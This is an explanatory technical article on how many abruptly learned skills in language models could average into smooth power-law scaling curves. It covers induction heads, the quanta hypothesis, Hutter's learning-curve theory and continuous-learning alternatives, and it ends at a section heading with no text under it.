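# How many abruptly learned skills add up to smooth aggregate scaling curves

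## Smooth loss curves and sudden learning

Neural scaling laws describe how a neural network's performance changes with the resources put into it. The best-known scaling law for language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is that average prediction error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the network gets larger, sees more text or trains for longer. But individual skills often don't improve smoothly. A network may show no sign of a skill for a long stretch of training and then acquire it quite quickly. One explanation is that a network learns a very large number of separate skills, each of them suddenly, and the average over so many small jumps looks smooth. Rival theories produce the same curves without any jumps.

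### Per-token loss, mean loss and reducible loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable.

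The penalty for one such prediction is the per-token loss, or cross-entropy. It equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A model that gave it 90% pays about 0.1, a model that gave it 50% pays 0.69, and a model that gave it 1% pays 4.6. The unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit. The mean loss is the average over all *n* tokens of a test text:

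$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on token *i*. This is what a training curve normally shows, a single number for what may be millions of separate predictions.

The mean loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If two continuations are equally likely, the best possible model gives each of them 50% and pays 0.69 nats. The floor that follows from this is the entropy of the text itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) puts the point separately for each length of context: given some number of preceding tokens, the loss can approach the entropy that remains after one has seen them, but only from above. Subtracting the floor from the mean loss leaves the reducible loss, the part that a better model could still remove. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive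 Generative Modeling*, wrote the two parts as

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *x* is the resource, $L_\infty$ the floor, and $x_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants to fit. On their reading, the second term estimates the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. That reading assumes that an infinitely large transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with unlimited data would match the text exactly.

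The floor has to be extrapolated, which is difficult for language. Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate from the largest language models of 2020. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at about 0.593 bits per byte of text in one test setting. The best model measured there, Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reaches 0.682. Their mean losses differ by only 7%, yet DeepSeek's model has twice as much reducible loss as Kimi. This comparison depends on the estimate of the floor. The same paper also tries using Kimi's own loss as the floor, which would leave that model with essentially no reducible loss.

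### Power laws on three axes

In a power law, multiplying the resource by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion, whatever the starting point. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) and found that the loss was proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a 5% reduction whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

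The scaling axes are the number of parameters, *N*, the amount of training data, *D*, and the number of training steps, *S*, where a step is one update of the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.76 for steps. The exponent for steps is much larger, but it applies to only part of the loss. Their formula for a partly trained model adds a term that depends on the model's size to a term that shrinks with training. Doubling the steps multiplies the second term by 0.59 and leaves the first unchanged. For parameters and data, they fitted the whole loss with no floor, although they noted that the curves must flatten before reaching zero.

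The regularity has held up well. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did more than 110 training runs with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on a mixture of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. The aggregate loss again followed a power law plus a floor on all three axes. On the step axis, this held only after an initial transient, a period that Kaplan's fits also leave out.

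None of these curves shows which abilities a model gains as its loss falls. Kaplan and his colleagues made this point in 2020 by comparing loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it. They thought smooth improvements in loss might likewise hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

### Two skills that arrive suddenly

The best-studied case of sudden learning in language models is the induction head. The layers of a transformer contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head carries information forward from the earlier B and makes B more probable as the next token. It depends on a partner head in an earlier layer that gives each position the identity of the previous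 token, so an ordinary transformer with a single layer cannot form the pair.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how much a model gains from a long context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the later token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. Induction heads formed in the same window. The mean loss curve showed a small bump at that point, the only place where it briefly got steeper instead of flattening out.

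The loss on individual tokens changed much more than the mean loss, in which increases and decreases partly cancel. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss on the last token of "The Dursleys" dropped sharply, since a model with induction heads can copy the ending from an earlier occurrence. The loss rose at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", and the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

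For small models, the link between the heads and the jump is causal. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could see the preceding token without help from another head, one-layer models also acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small trained models eliminated much of the benefit they got from context. The evidence for large models is correlational, and it comes from as few as 15 snapshots per run, so the timing of the jump is also less precise.

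A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is short compared with a large model's whole training run, but the amount of data the model has seen still doubles in that time. The timing also varies between models. In the small baseline model of *What Survives the Reset* (2026), induction heads form between about 15 and 30 million words, which is also a doubling but happens more than a hundred times earlier. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that the heads form very early in models of every size with at least two layers, and treats when and why they form as an open problem.

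The other case is a small transformer that learns to recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. Its loss stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops abruptly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that this pattern is common when transformers learn mathematical or algorithmic tasks. A plausible reason is that the network has to bring together the symbols at mirrored positions and compare them, and neither step is of much use without the other. Training would then strengthen each step only slowly at first, but every improvement in one would make improving the other more useful. The same reasoning fits the induction head and its partner. This explanation of the steep drop is a conjecture, but the drop itself is easy to observe here because the network learns only one task, so its loss isn't averaged with the losses on other tasks.

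Both are cases of suddenness during a single training run, where researchers test the same network repeatedly as it learns. To look for suddenness across model size, researchers instead train several networks of different sizes, test each one when it is finished, and plot the scores against size. An ability that appears suddenly on such a plot is usually called an emergent ability, which Jason Wei and colleagues defined in 2022 as one "not present in smaller models but … present in larger models" (quoted in *Position*, 2025). Each point on the plot is a separate network with its own random starting point, or seed. Researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real. Some blame the scoring rule, while *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points to differences between seeds.

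A skill that appears suddenly during training need not appear suddenly as model size increases. Induction heads form abruptly in training, but the benefit of context ends up at about 0.4 nats across models of many sizes, so a plot of that score against size would show no jump among models with more than one layer. An ability that every small model lacks could also develop gradually while a large model trains.

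### Many small drops in one average

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, August 2022) describes grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. It calls a sudden improvement in one capability during training a phase change. Neel Nanda suggested, in what he labelled as speculation, that phase changes are everywhere. Each mechanism inside a large model may form abruptly, but there are many of them and they form at different times, so a smooth loss curve would be "actually the average of many small phase changes". He added that scaling laws might follow from the statistics of how such mechanisms are distributed.

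His evidence came mostly from small models. A one-layer transformer learned to add five-digit numbers, producing six digits for each answer, and the loss on each digit dropped suddenly at its own point in training. The total loss curve had several small bumps. Six drops are few enough to see, but a language model presumably has vastly more. Suppose that a skill helps on one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats. Learning it suddenly would lower the mean loss by 0.0002 nats. Kaplan and his colleagues found that repeated runs of the same small model differed by about 0.05 nats, 250 times as much, so nobody would find the drop by looking at the mean. The induction bump is visible because repetition is so common in text that one mechanism affects a large share of all tokens.

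Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that breakthroughs happen often throughout training and that averaging obscures them. Many small drops in loss at different times are enough to produce a smooth curve, but the curve follows a power law only if the drops come in particular proportions. The quanta hypothesis explains these proportions by assuming that some skills are useful far more often than others, in a power-law pattern. Michaud (2023) summarised the hypothesis in a short talk, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*.

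Psychologists have had a similar debate about animals. The textbook learning curve, in which performance rises gradually over many trials, usually comes from averaging a group. In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined animals individually and found that most went abruptly from untrained to trained behaviour. The group curve was gradual because they did so at different times. *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning, traces the worry about group averages back to the 1930s and agrees that they obscure how quickly many individual animals become expert.

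That did not settle how abrupt the individual curves are. Harris, a psychologist, fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning to approach a food magazine. Many rats began responding late, as a sudden-learning account predicts, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. A model in which the association grows a little on every trial, but affects behaviour only after it passes a threshold, fitted each rat's responses equally well. So even a late and fairly sharp onset can come from a gradual process.

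The comparison with neural networks is loose, since a group curve averages over animals and the mean loss averages over one network's predictions. But the statistical problem is the same, and William Estes had identified it by the 1950s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, reports his warning that endlessly many kinds of individual curve can produce the same mean curve. A hundred rats that each jump from ignorance to mastery on a different day can give the same average as a hundred rats that all improve slowly together.

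Some early evidence from networks seems to favour gradual learning. Henighan and colleagues found that the loss on individual images fell with model size in the same way as the mean loss over all images. But each 32-by-32-pixel image in their data was a sequence of 3,072 tokens, so the loss on one image is itself an average over thousands of predictions. That average could hide sudden changes in individual predictions, just as the mean over all images could. The result is therefore compatible with sudden learning but doesn't show that it occurs.

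## Theory with discrete skills: from skill frequencies to a power-law loss

Sudden learning can add up to a power law even without a neural network. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power law and settled on one that only memorises. Each training example contains a single feature, such as a word, and a label that depends only on that feature. The learner stores each feature with its label, so it learns the feature completely the first time it appears. After that it recalls the label, so it makes errors only on new features.

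Suppose that feature *k* occurs in a fraction $p_k$ of examples. The probability that it hasn't appeared in the first *D* examples is $(1-p_k)^D$, and the probability that the next example contains it is $p_k$. The learner makes an error when both are true, so its expected error is

$$E(D) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\,(1-p_k)^D$$

The shape of this curve depends on the frequencies. With *m* equally common features, the error falls exponentially, as about $e^{-D/m}$. If the frequencies instead follow a Zipf distribution, a power law with $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ for some positive α, the error falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast between equal and Zipf frequencies and treats Hutter's model and the quanta hypothesis as two versions of one result.

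The exponent comes from the boundary between seen and unseen features, which moves towards rarer features as data accumulates. After *D* examples, the learner has almost certainly met every feature much more common than one in *D*, and has almost certainly missed any given feature much rarer than that. The boundary lies at the rank where $p_k = 1/D$, which grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The features beyond rank *k* together make up a share of the data proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, so the share beyond the boundary is proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

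Hutter wanted to explain why measured exponents are so small. A model with a fixed number of parameters typically improves as $D^{-1/2}$ or $D^{-1}$, depending on the loss function, whereas Kaplan and his colleagues measured an exponent of 0.095 for language models. In Hutter's model, α = 1 gives an exponent of 0.5 and α = 0.1 gives 0.091, and fits to simulated data came close to both. A power law in the error is only weak evidence for power-law frequencies, because frequencies that decline exponentially with rank also produce one, with an exponent of 1. Within this model, the small size of the exponent is evidence of a long tail of rare features.

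Real text fits the model over a limited range. Hutter computed the learning curve for classifying words, using the first 20,469 words of a book. The curve was close to a power law, but a finite text has a finite vocabulary, so the error falls exponentially once the learner has seen almost every word. For a loss such as cross-entropy, noise in the labels leaves the power law unchanged and adds a floor and a term that shrinks faster, as 1/*D*.

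Hutter called the model "admittedly totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", although he thought it captured a true reason for the scaling laws. The model is a pure memoriser, so it never gets an unfamiliar example right, and it accounts for the amount of data but not the size of a network.

### The quanta hypothesis and its central derivation

The quanta hypothesis keeps Hutter's arithmetic and replaces features with skills. In the full paper on it, Michaud and his co-authors Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark define a quantum as an indivisible module of a network that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. They make three assumptions:

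- Discreteness: a problem such as predicting text breaks down into a countable set of quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
- Order of usefulness: some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Its loss then depends only on how many it has learned.
- Power-law use frequencies: the *k*-th most used quantum helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

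Let *n* be the number of quanta that a network has learned. Written out in full, the use frequencies are

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all *k*, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. That sum is finite only if α is positive.

The basic derivation also assumes that the prediction of each token depends on exactly one quantum. Michaud and his co-authors call such tokens monogenic, after inherited traits that depend on a single gene. A token has loss *b* before the network learns the relevant quantum and *a* afterwards, with the same *a* and *b* for every quantum. The mean loss is then

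$$L_n = \sum_{k\le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k>n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The constant *a* is the floor, and the rest is the reducible loss. It is proportional to the share of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. For large *n*, an integral approximates the sum over the missing quanta:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

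which gives

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\;n^{-\alpha}$$

The reducible loss therefore falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. Its exponent is one less than that of the frequencies because the loss is a sum over all the missing quanta.

When α = 0.5, the most used quantum helps on 38% of tokens and the hundredth on 0.04%. A network that has learned the first 100 quanta lacks the one it needs on 7.6% of tokens. With the first 400, that falls to 3.8%, so learning four times as many quanta halves the reducible loss.

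### Exponents for parameters, data and training steps

Nobody sets the number of quanta, *n*, directly when training a network, so predicting a scaling law requires a rule for calculating *n* from the number of parameters, the amount of data or the number of training steps.

To derive how loss scales with parameters, Michaud et al. assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *C*. A network with *N* parameters then has room for *N*/*C* quanta, so *n* is proportional to *N* and $\alpha_N = \alpha$.

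For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A set of *D* examples contains about $Dp_k$ that use quantum *k*. The last quantum that the network can learn is the one for which this number is just τ:

$$D\,p_n = \tau \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - L_\infty \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

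So $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is Hutter's exponent. His learner is the case τ = 1.

This rule is meant for training that passes over a fixed dataset many times, where the dataset's content limits what the network learns. Large language models may see most of their text only once, so the limit may instead be how quickly the network learns each quantum. A rarely used quantum contributes to few updates, so its learning time is plausibly proportional to $1/p_k$. If the most used quantum takes *T* steps, the *n*-th takes $Tn^{\alpha+1}$. After *S* steps the network has learned $(S/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, so $\alpha_S$ is also $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

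With α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for parameters and 1/3 for data and steps. Halving the reducible loss requires four times as many quanta, which takes four times the parameters but eight times the data or eight times the steps. The data requirement grows faster because a quantum four times further down the list is eight times rarer ($4^{1.5} = 8$), and the training set must contain τ examples of it.

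The theory thus predicts that $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, which is always smaller than $\alpha_N$. The difference is slight at the low exponents typical of language models. For example, if $\alpha_N$ is 0.08, the predicted $\alpha_D$ is 0.074, so testing the relation requires precise measurements. The theory also predicts how to divide resources between parameters and data. Extra capacity is useful only if there is enough data to fill it, and the data needed to fill the capacity of *N* parameters is proportional to $N^{\alpha+1}$.

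The rules for converting resources into quanta are cruder than the derivation of $n^{-\alpha}$. In this theory, parameters only provide room for quanta, and only the scarcer resource limits *n*. Michaud and his co-authors point out that larger real networks also learn more from the same data, so one can trade parameters against data. There is also no strong reason for every quantum to take up the same space. If rarer skills were more complicated and the space needed grew as $k^{c}$, $\alpha_N$ would drop to $\alpha/(1+c)$ while $\alpha_D$ stayed the same.

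### Why more examples per quantum mean less noise

Hutter's model learns a feature from a single example, so which features it learns depends partly on chance. A feature expected to appear once in a training set of a given size is missing from 37% of such sets, while a rarer feature may appear early by luck. The power law therefore holds for the average over many training sets, and individual runs vary around it.

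A higher threshold reduces this scatter, because the number of examples of a quantum fluctuates by roughly the square root of its expected value, so the relative fluctuation shrinks as the threshold rises. With τ = 1, the chance of learning a quantum rises from 10% to 90% as the expected number of examples goes from 0.1 to 2.3, a 22-fold range of frequencies. With τ = 100, the same rise takes place between 87 and 113 expected examples, a 1.3-fold range. Almost every quantum is then clearly common enough to be learned or clearly too rare, so different training sets of the same size yield nearly the same list of learned quanta. Michaud and his co-authors give this as an advantage of their theory over Hutter's.

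The advantage is smaller than it may sound. Hutter counted an error as 0 or 1 on one new example at a time, so the raw errors from a single run didn't form a curve. When he averaged the errors made so far, the noise relative to the mean shrank as $D^{-1/(2+2\alpha)}$, and one run gave a very clean curve after about 500 examples. So even with τ = 1, large numbers of features make the curve smooth. A higher threshold matters more for the claim that networks learn quanta in a regular order.

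### Why the steps vanish from view

The mean loss in this theory is a staircase. Its steps are invisible because of how small each becomes compared with the loss that remains. After *n* quanta, the next one removes about $(b-a)\,n^{-(\alpha+1)}/\zeta(\alpha+1)$, and the reducible loss is $(b-a)\,n^{-\alpha}/(\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1))$. Dividing the first by the second leaves

$$\frac{\text{drop from the next quantum}}{\text{reducible loss}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

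With α = 0.5, learning one more quantum removes about 5% of the reducible loss when the network has already learned ten quanta, 0.05% when it has learned 1,000, and 0.00005% when it has learned a million. At 1,000 quanta and a reducible loss of 1 nat, the next quantum lowers the loss by 0.0005 nats, a hundredth of the variation between repeated runs in Kaplan's experiments.

The steps also get closer together as *n* grows. In the theory, each quantum needs about $1+(\alpha+1)/n$ times as much data as the one before, so at *n* = 1,000 the next quantum needs only 0.15% more. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the width and height of the steps shrink at the same rate, so the overall slope stays constant.

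A visible bump in the loss curve, such as the one from induction heads, appears only if one quantum affects far more of the loss than its neighbours in the order, or if several quanta are learned together. Otherwise the steps are so small that replacing them with gentle slopes would give the same mean loss. This is why theories without discrete skills can predict the same power law.

### Skills that differ in value

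The derivation supposed that every quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount. It is easy to think of reasons why this would be wrong. A network that lacks the relevant skill might fall back on how common each token is in general. If a quantum's job is to predict one particular token, the loss without it is then $-\ln p_k$, which is larger for rarer tokens. Suppose also that learning the quantum takes that loss to zero. In an appendix, Michaud and his co-authors show that the reducible loss then has the form

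$$L_n \approx n^{-\alpha}\,(A + B\ln n)$$

with constants *A* and *B* that depend on α. They add that the logarithmic term can be ignored for very large *n*, but this holds only for the slope. The term itself keeps growing relative to the plain power law. On logarithmic axes the slope is $-\alpha + 1/(\ln n + A/B)$, which approaches −α extremely slowly. With α = 0.5, the apparent exponent is 0.40 at 1,000 quanta and 0.44 at a million. With α = 0.08 it would be only about 0.045 at a million quanta. So the curve could pass for a power law over any range that one can measure, and still give the wrong value for α.

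The $n^{-\alpha}$ scaling remains exact when starting losses differ, as long as every gain is equal. The same appendix considers a network in which each quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a constant factor *C*, and so lowers the loss on that token by ln *C*, whatever the loss was before.

A systematic trend in the gains would change the exponent. If the gains shrank with rank as $k^{-\gamma}$, the reducible loss would fall as $n^{-(\alpha+\gamma)}$. The data needed to learn a skill would still depend only on its frequency, so $\alpha_D$ would be $(\alpha+\gamma)/(\alpha+1)$, and the predicted relation between the parameter and data exponents would fail even though every skill was discrete. If that relation fails, it is stronger evidence against the simple version of the theory than against discreteness.

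### Tokens that need several skills

Predicting the next word of a physics lecture presumably takes grammar, vocabulary and some physics. Tokens whose prediction depends on several quanta are called polygenic, by analogy with traits such as height that depend on many genes. Their effect on the scaling law depends on how the quanta combine.

In the easiest case, the effects of quanta add, so each quantum lowers the loss on every token it helps with by a fixed amount, regardless of which others the network has learned. The mean loss is then still a sum over quanta and still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. But the loss on a single token now falls in many small steps at different scales, and a token that depends on enough quanta would seem to improve continuously.

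Suppose that a token needs *m* quanta and its loss stays high until the network has learned all of them. Let *u* be the missing quanta's share of the total use frequency. If the *m* quanta are independent draws from the list, the token is still unlearned with probability $1-(1-u)^m$. This is close to *mu* when *u* is small, so the exponent stays the same but the loss is up to *m* times as high. With α = 0.5, *m* = 5 and 100 learned quanta, 33% of tokens remain unlearned, compared with 7.6% for *m* = 1. If any one of the *m* quanta is enough, the token is unlearned with probability $u^m$ and the exponent becomes *m*α. Redundant skills would therefore make the loss fall much faster than the frequencies alone suggest.

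Michaud and his co-authors thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. This is hard to test because some tokens are polygenic, meaning that several quanta affect the loss on them. A sharp drop in a token's loss suggests one quantum and a gradual decline suggests many, so quanta can explain almost any loss curve. Michaud's team conceded that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler account.

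### Skills learned late or never

A network doesn't have to learn quanta in exact order of frequency. Suppose that some arrive at up to three times the position their rank would suggest. At position *n*, the network still has every quantum up to rank *n*/3, so its reducible loss is at most what a perfectly ordered network would have had at *n*/3. For α = 0.5, this bound is 1.7 times the perfectly ordered network's loss at every point, and the exponent does not change. If the network instead learned a finite list of quanta in random order, regardless of frequency, the expected loss would fall linearly with the number learned.

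Some skills may never arrive, for example because the architecture can't express them. Consider a network that works through the list in order but permanently misses every *M*-th quantum. The missed quanta account for a share of tokens equal to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p_{jM} = M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Of the quanta beyond rank *n*, the network can still learn a fraction 1 − 1/*M*. Its mean loss at position *n* is therefore

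$$L_n \approx a + (b-a)\left[M^{-(\alpha+1)} + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right]$$

Regular gaps in what the network learns leave the exponent unchanged but raise the loss floor. With *M* = 10 and α = 0.5, the network never learns the right quantum for 3.2% of tokens. Fitting a power law plus a constant would still recover α correctly, but a reader might mistake the constant for the entropy of text, when part of it comes from missing skills. Subtracting the true entropy instead would make the curve seem to bend away from a power law as it approached the higher floor. A good fit is therefore possible whether a model has learned every quantum up to rank *n* or has regular gaps, and can't be used to distinguish the two.

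### Where the frequencies come from

Independence is a stronger assumption than exact order. Multiplication, for example, builds on addition. Michaud and his co-authors suggest that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. When a network learned a skill would then depend on the skill's prerequisites as well as how often it was useful.

*Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* derives learning curves for synthetic data from grammars whose rules build sequences out of nested parts, with some rules much more common than others in a Zipf pattern. When the task is to classify whole sequences, the Zipf pattern sets the exponent of the learning curve, as in Hutter's model. When the task is to predict the next token, the exponent depends only on the hierarchy. Language models are trained on next-token prediction, so this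 result is a serious problem for any attempt to infer a scaling exponent directly from the frequencies in a text. It is less clearly a problem for the quanta hypothesis, because a quantum need not correspond to a single grammatical rule.

The quanta hypothesis assumes that the frequencies with which skills are used follow a power law. Word frequencies make this plausible, but skills may be distributed differently from words. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* offers a possible explanation from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters. In one regime of its model, the data splits into discrete subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, as the quanta hypothesis requires. But scaling also follows a power law in another regime, where a single continuous structure dominates the data, so the model allows for quanta but does not favour them.

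### Step-like learning from gradient descent

Everything so far has taken sudden learning as a premise. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, derive it from the way networks train. They start from the fact that a layer consists of interchangeable units, such as neurons or attention heads, and that training usually begins with weights close to zero. For small weights, they prove that many kinds of layer reduce to the same approximate form, in which the output depends on products of pairs of weights within a unit:

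$$f_x(W) \approx f_x(0) + \mathrm{Tr}\left[WW^{\top}A(x)\right]$$

Here *W* holds the weights, *x* is the input, and the matrix *A*(*x*) contains everything specific to the architecture. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The products of weights cause the delay. A neuron in a simple network affects the output through its incoming weight times its outgoing weight. While both are tiny, neither is of much use without the other, so growth starts slowly and then speeds up. The two steps in the palindrome task may also be of little use without each other.

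In the simplest solvable case, the features that the network learns don't interact. The strength $z_k$ of feature *k* then follows the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards the limit of its food supply:

$$\frac{dz_k}{dt} = z_k\,(r_k - C_k z_k)$$

The growth rate $r_k$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with the correct output, and $C_k$ measures the feature's own size in the data. From a tiny initial value ε, the strength grows exponentially and then levels off at $r_k/C_k$. It gets halfway there at about

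$$t_k^* \approx \frac{1}{r_k}\ln\frac{r_k}{C_k\,\varepsilon}$$

A feature with half the growth rate takes roughly twice as long to appear. The total loss goes through a series of plateaus and drops each time another feature appears.

These drops are sharp only relative to the wait before them. If a feature starts at one ten-thousandth of its final strength, its squared-error loss completes 10% of its drop at time $6.3/r_k$ and 90% at $10.0/r_k$, a ratio of 1.6. Starting at one hundred-millionth reduces the ratio to 1.24. Ziyin and colleagues compare this to phase transitions in physics, which are perfectly sharp only in an infinite system. For any nonzero starting value the process is smooth, so learning in this theory is only approximately discrete.

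The step from single features to a power law is the same as before. Suppose that growth rates fall with rank as $k^{-g}$ and that the loss at stake in each feature falls as $k^{-v}$. By time *t*, the network has learned the features up to a rank proportional to $t^{1/g}$, and adding up the loss at stake in the rest gives

$$L(t) - L_\infty \propto t^{-(v-1)/g}$$

as starting values approach zero, with *t* measured in units of ln(1/ε).

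The quanta hypothesis is a special case of this formula. If every training example involves just one feature, feature *k* occurs in a fraction $p_k$ of examples, and the features are otherwise alike, then the growth rate and the loss at stake are both proportional to $p_k$. Both *g* and *v* therefore equal α + 1, and the exponent becomes α/(α+1), the same as $\alpha_S$. It also follows that the learning time is proportional to $1/p_k$, which Michaud and his co-authors had to assume.

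In experiments, the quadratic form matched small networks of several types almost exactly when their initial weights had a scale of 0.01, but visibly departed from them at a scale of 0.2. Ziyin and colleagues also built a network that received a set of cosine waves as ready-made features, with strengths chosen to follow a power law. Its loss fell slightly faster than predicted because the initial weights weren't infinitely small. On the same task, the loss of an ordinary network that received the raw input didn't follow a power law.

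That contrast reflects the theory's largest assumption, which is that growth rates and the loss at stake follow power laws. Ziyin and colleagues leave open whether realistic data and architectures produce these power laws. The exact solutions also require squared error instead of cross-entropy, and either features that don't interact or similarly special conditions on the data. In general, features can slow or speed up each other's growth, and the equations have no explicit solution. The proof of the quadratic form requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used rectified linear unit. Bias terms and normalisation layers need separate treatment. The resulting scaling law applies only to training time, not to model size or the amount of data.

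The quadratic form also leaves out the mechanism of induction heads, which depend on selecting particular positions in the context. The weights that make this selection enter only through products of four weights, so to leading order a full attention head averages over all positions in its context. Some plateaus in the experiments also had no counterpart in the quadratic form, and Ziyin and colleagues attribute these to the higher-order terms.

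## Theory with continuous features: the same curve without sudden learning

If the loss on each skill declines gradually instead of suddenly, the mean loss still follows a power law with the same exponent as in the previous section. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that skills are learned suddenly. Several theories do not assume sudden learning.

### Why the shape of each drop doesn't matter

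To leave open whether the things a network learns are discrete, call them components. Component *k* affects a fraction $p_k = c\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of tokens, and the network learns it at a rate proportional to that fraction. After training time *t*, the reducible loss on those tokens is $b\,f(p_k t)$, where *b* is its starting value and *f* is some curve that falls from 1 to 0. Every component follows the same curve, but rarer ones take longer over it. The total is

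$$L(t)-L_\infty = b\sum_k p_k\,f(p_k t) \approx b\int_0^\infty p_k\,f(p_k t)\,dk$$

Changing the variable of integration from *k* to $u = p_k t$ brings the time dependence outside the integral:

$$L(t)-L_\infty \approx \frac{b\,c^{1/(\alpha+1)}}{\alpha+1}\left[\int_0^\infty u^{-1/(\alpha+1)}f(u)\,du\right]t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

The shape of the drop affects only the number in brackets. With α = 0.5, that number is 3 if each component's loss falls in a single step at $p_k t = 1$, and 2.68 if it decays exponentially, as $e^{-p_k t}$. On logarithmic axes, the two totals are parallel lines 11% apart. If the steps came at $p_k t = 0.71$ instead, the lines would coincide.

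In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear network to reproduce 1,024 features whose frequencies follow a power law. In the simplest version, each feature has its own weight, which approaches its target exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. The measured exponents matched the formula, which reduces to α/(α+1) when all features are equally important. At one point in training, the network had learned about 400 features and barely started on the rest. So a network can also learn features in a clear order, from common to rare, when it learns each one gradually.

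Hutter's memorising learner leads to almost the same equation, since $p_k(1-p_k)^D$ is close to $p_k e^{-p_k D}$ when the frequencies are small. But in Hutter's model the exponential comes from averaging over training sets in which a feature first appears at different points. The same formula therefore describes both a single network that learns gradually and an average over many learners that learn suddenly.

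The cancellation holds only if each component's loss falls quickly enough for the integral to be finite. If that loss has a tail that declines only as $u^{-\beta}$, with β smaller than α/(α+1), the remaining loss on the common components eventually exceeds the loss on the rare ones that the network has hardly begun to learn. The total loss then falls as $t^{-\beta}$. In general, the smaller of the two exponents determines how fast the total loss falls.

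A similar argument applies to model size. Suppose a network has room for *n* components, and the loss on component *k* depends only on the ratio *k*/*n*, rising smoothly from zero for common components to its full value for rare ones. The sum over components is still proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, as long as the loss on the most common ones is small enough. The predicted relation between the exponents for parameters and data, $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, therefore also holds for components that a network learns gradually. Measuring those exponents tests the assumptions about frequencies, capacity and order, but it can't show whether the network learns each component suddenly or gradually.

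### Abruptness depends on the axis

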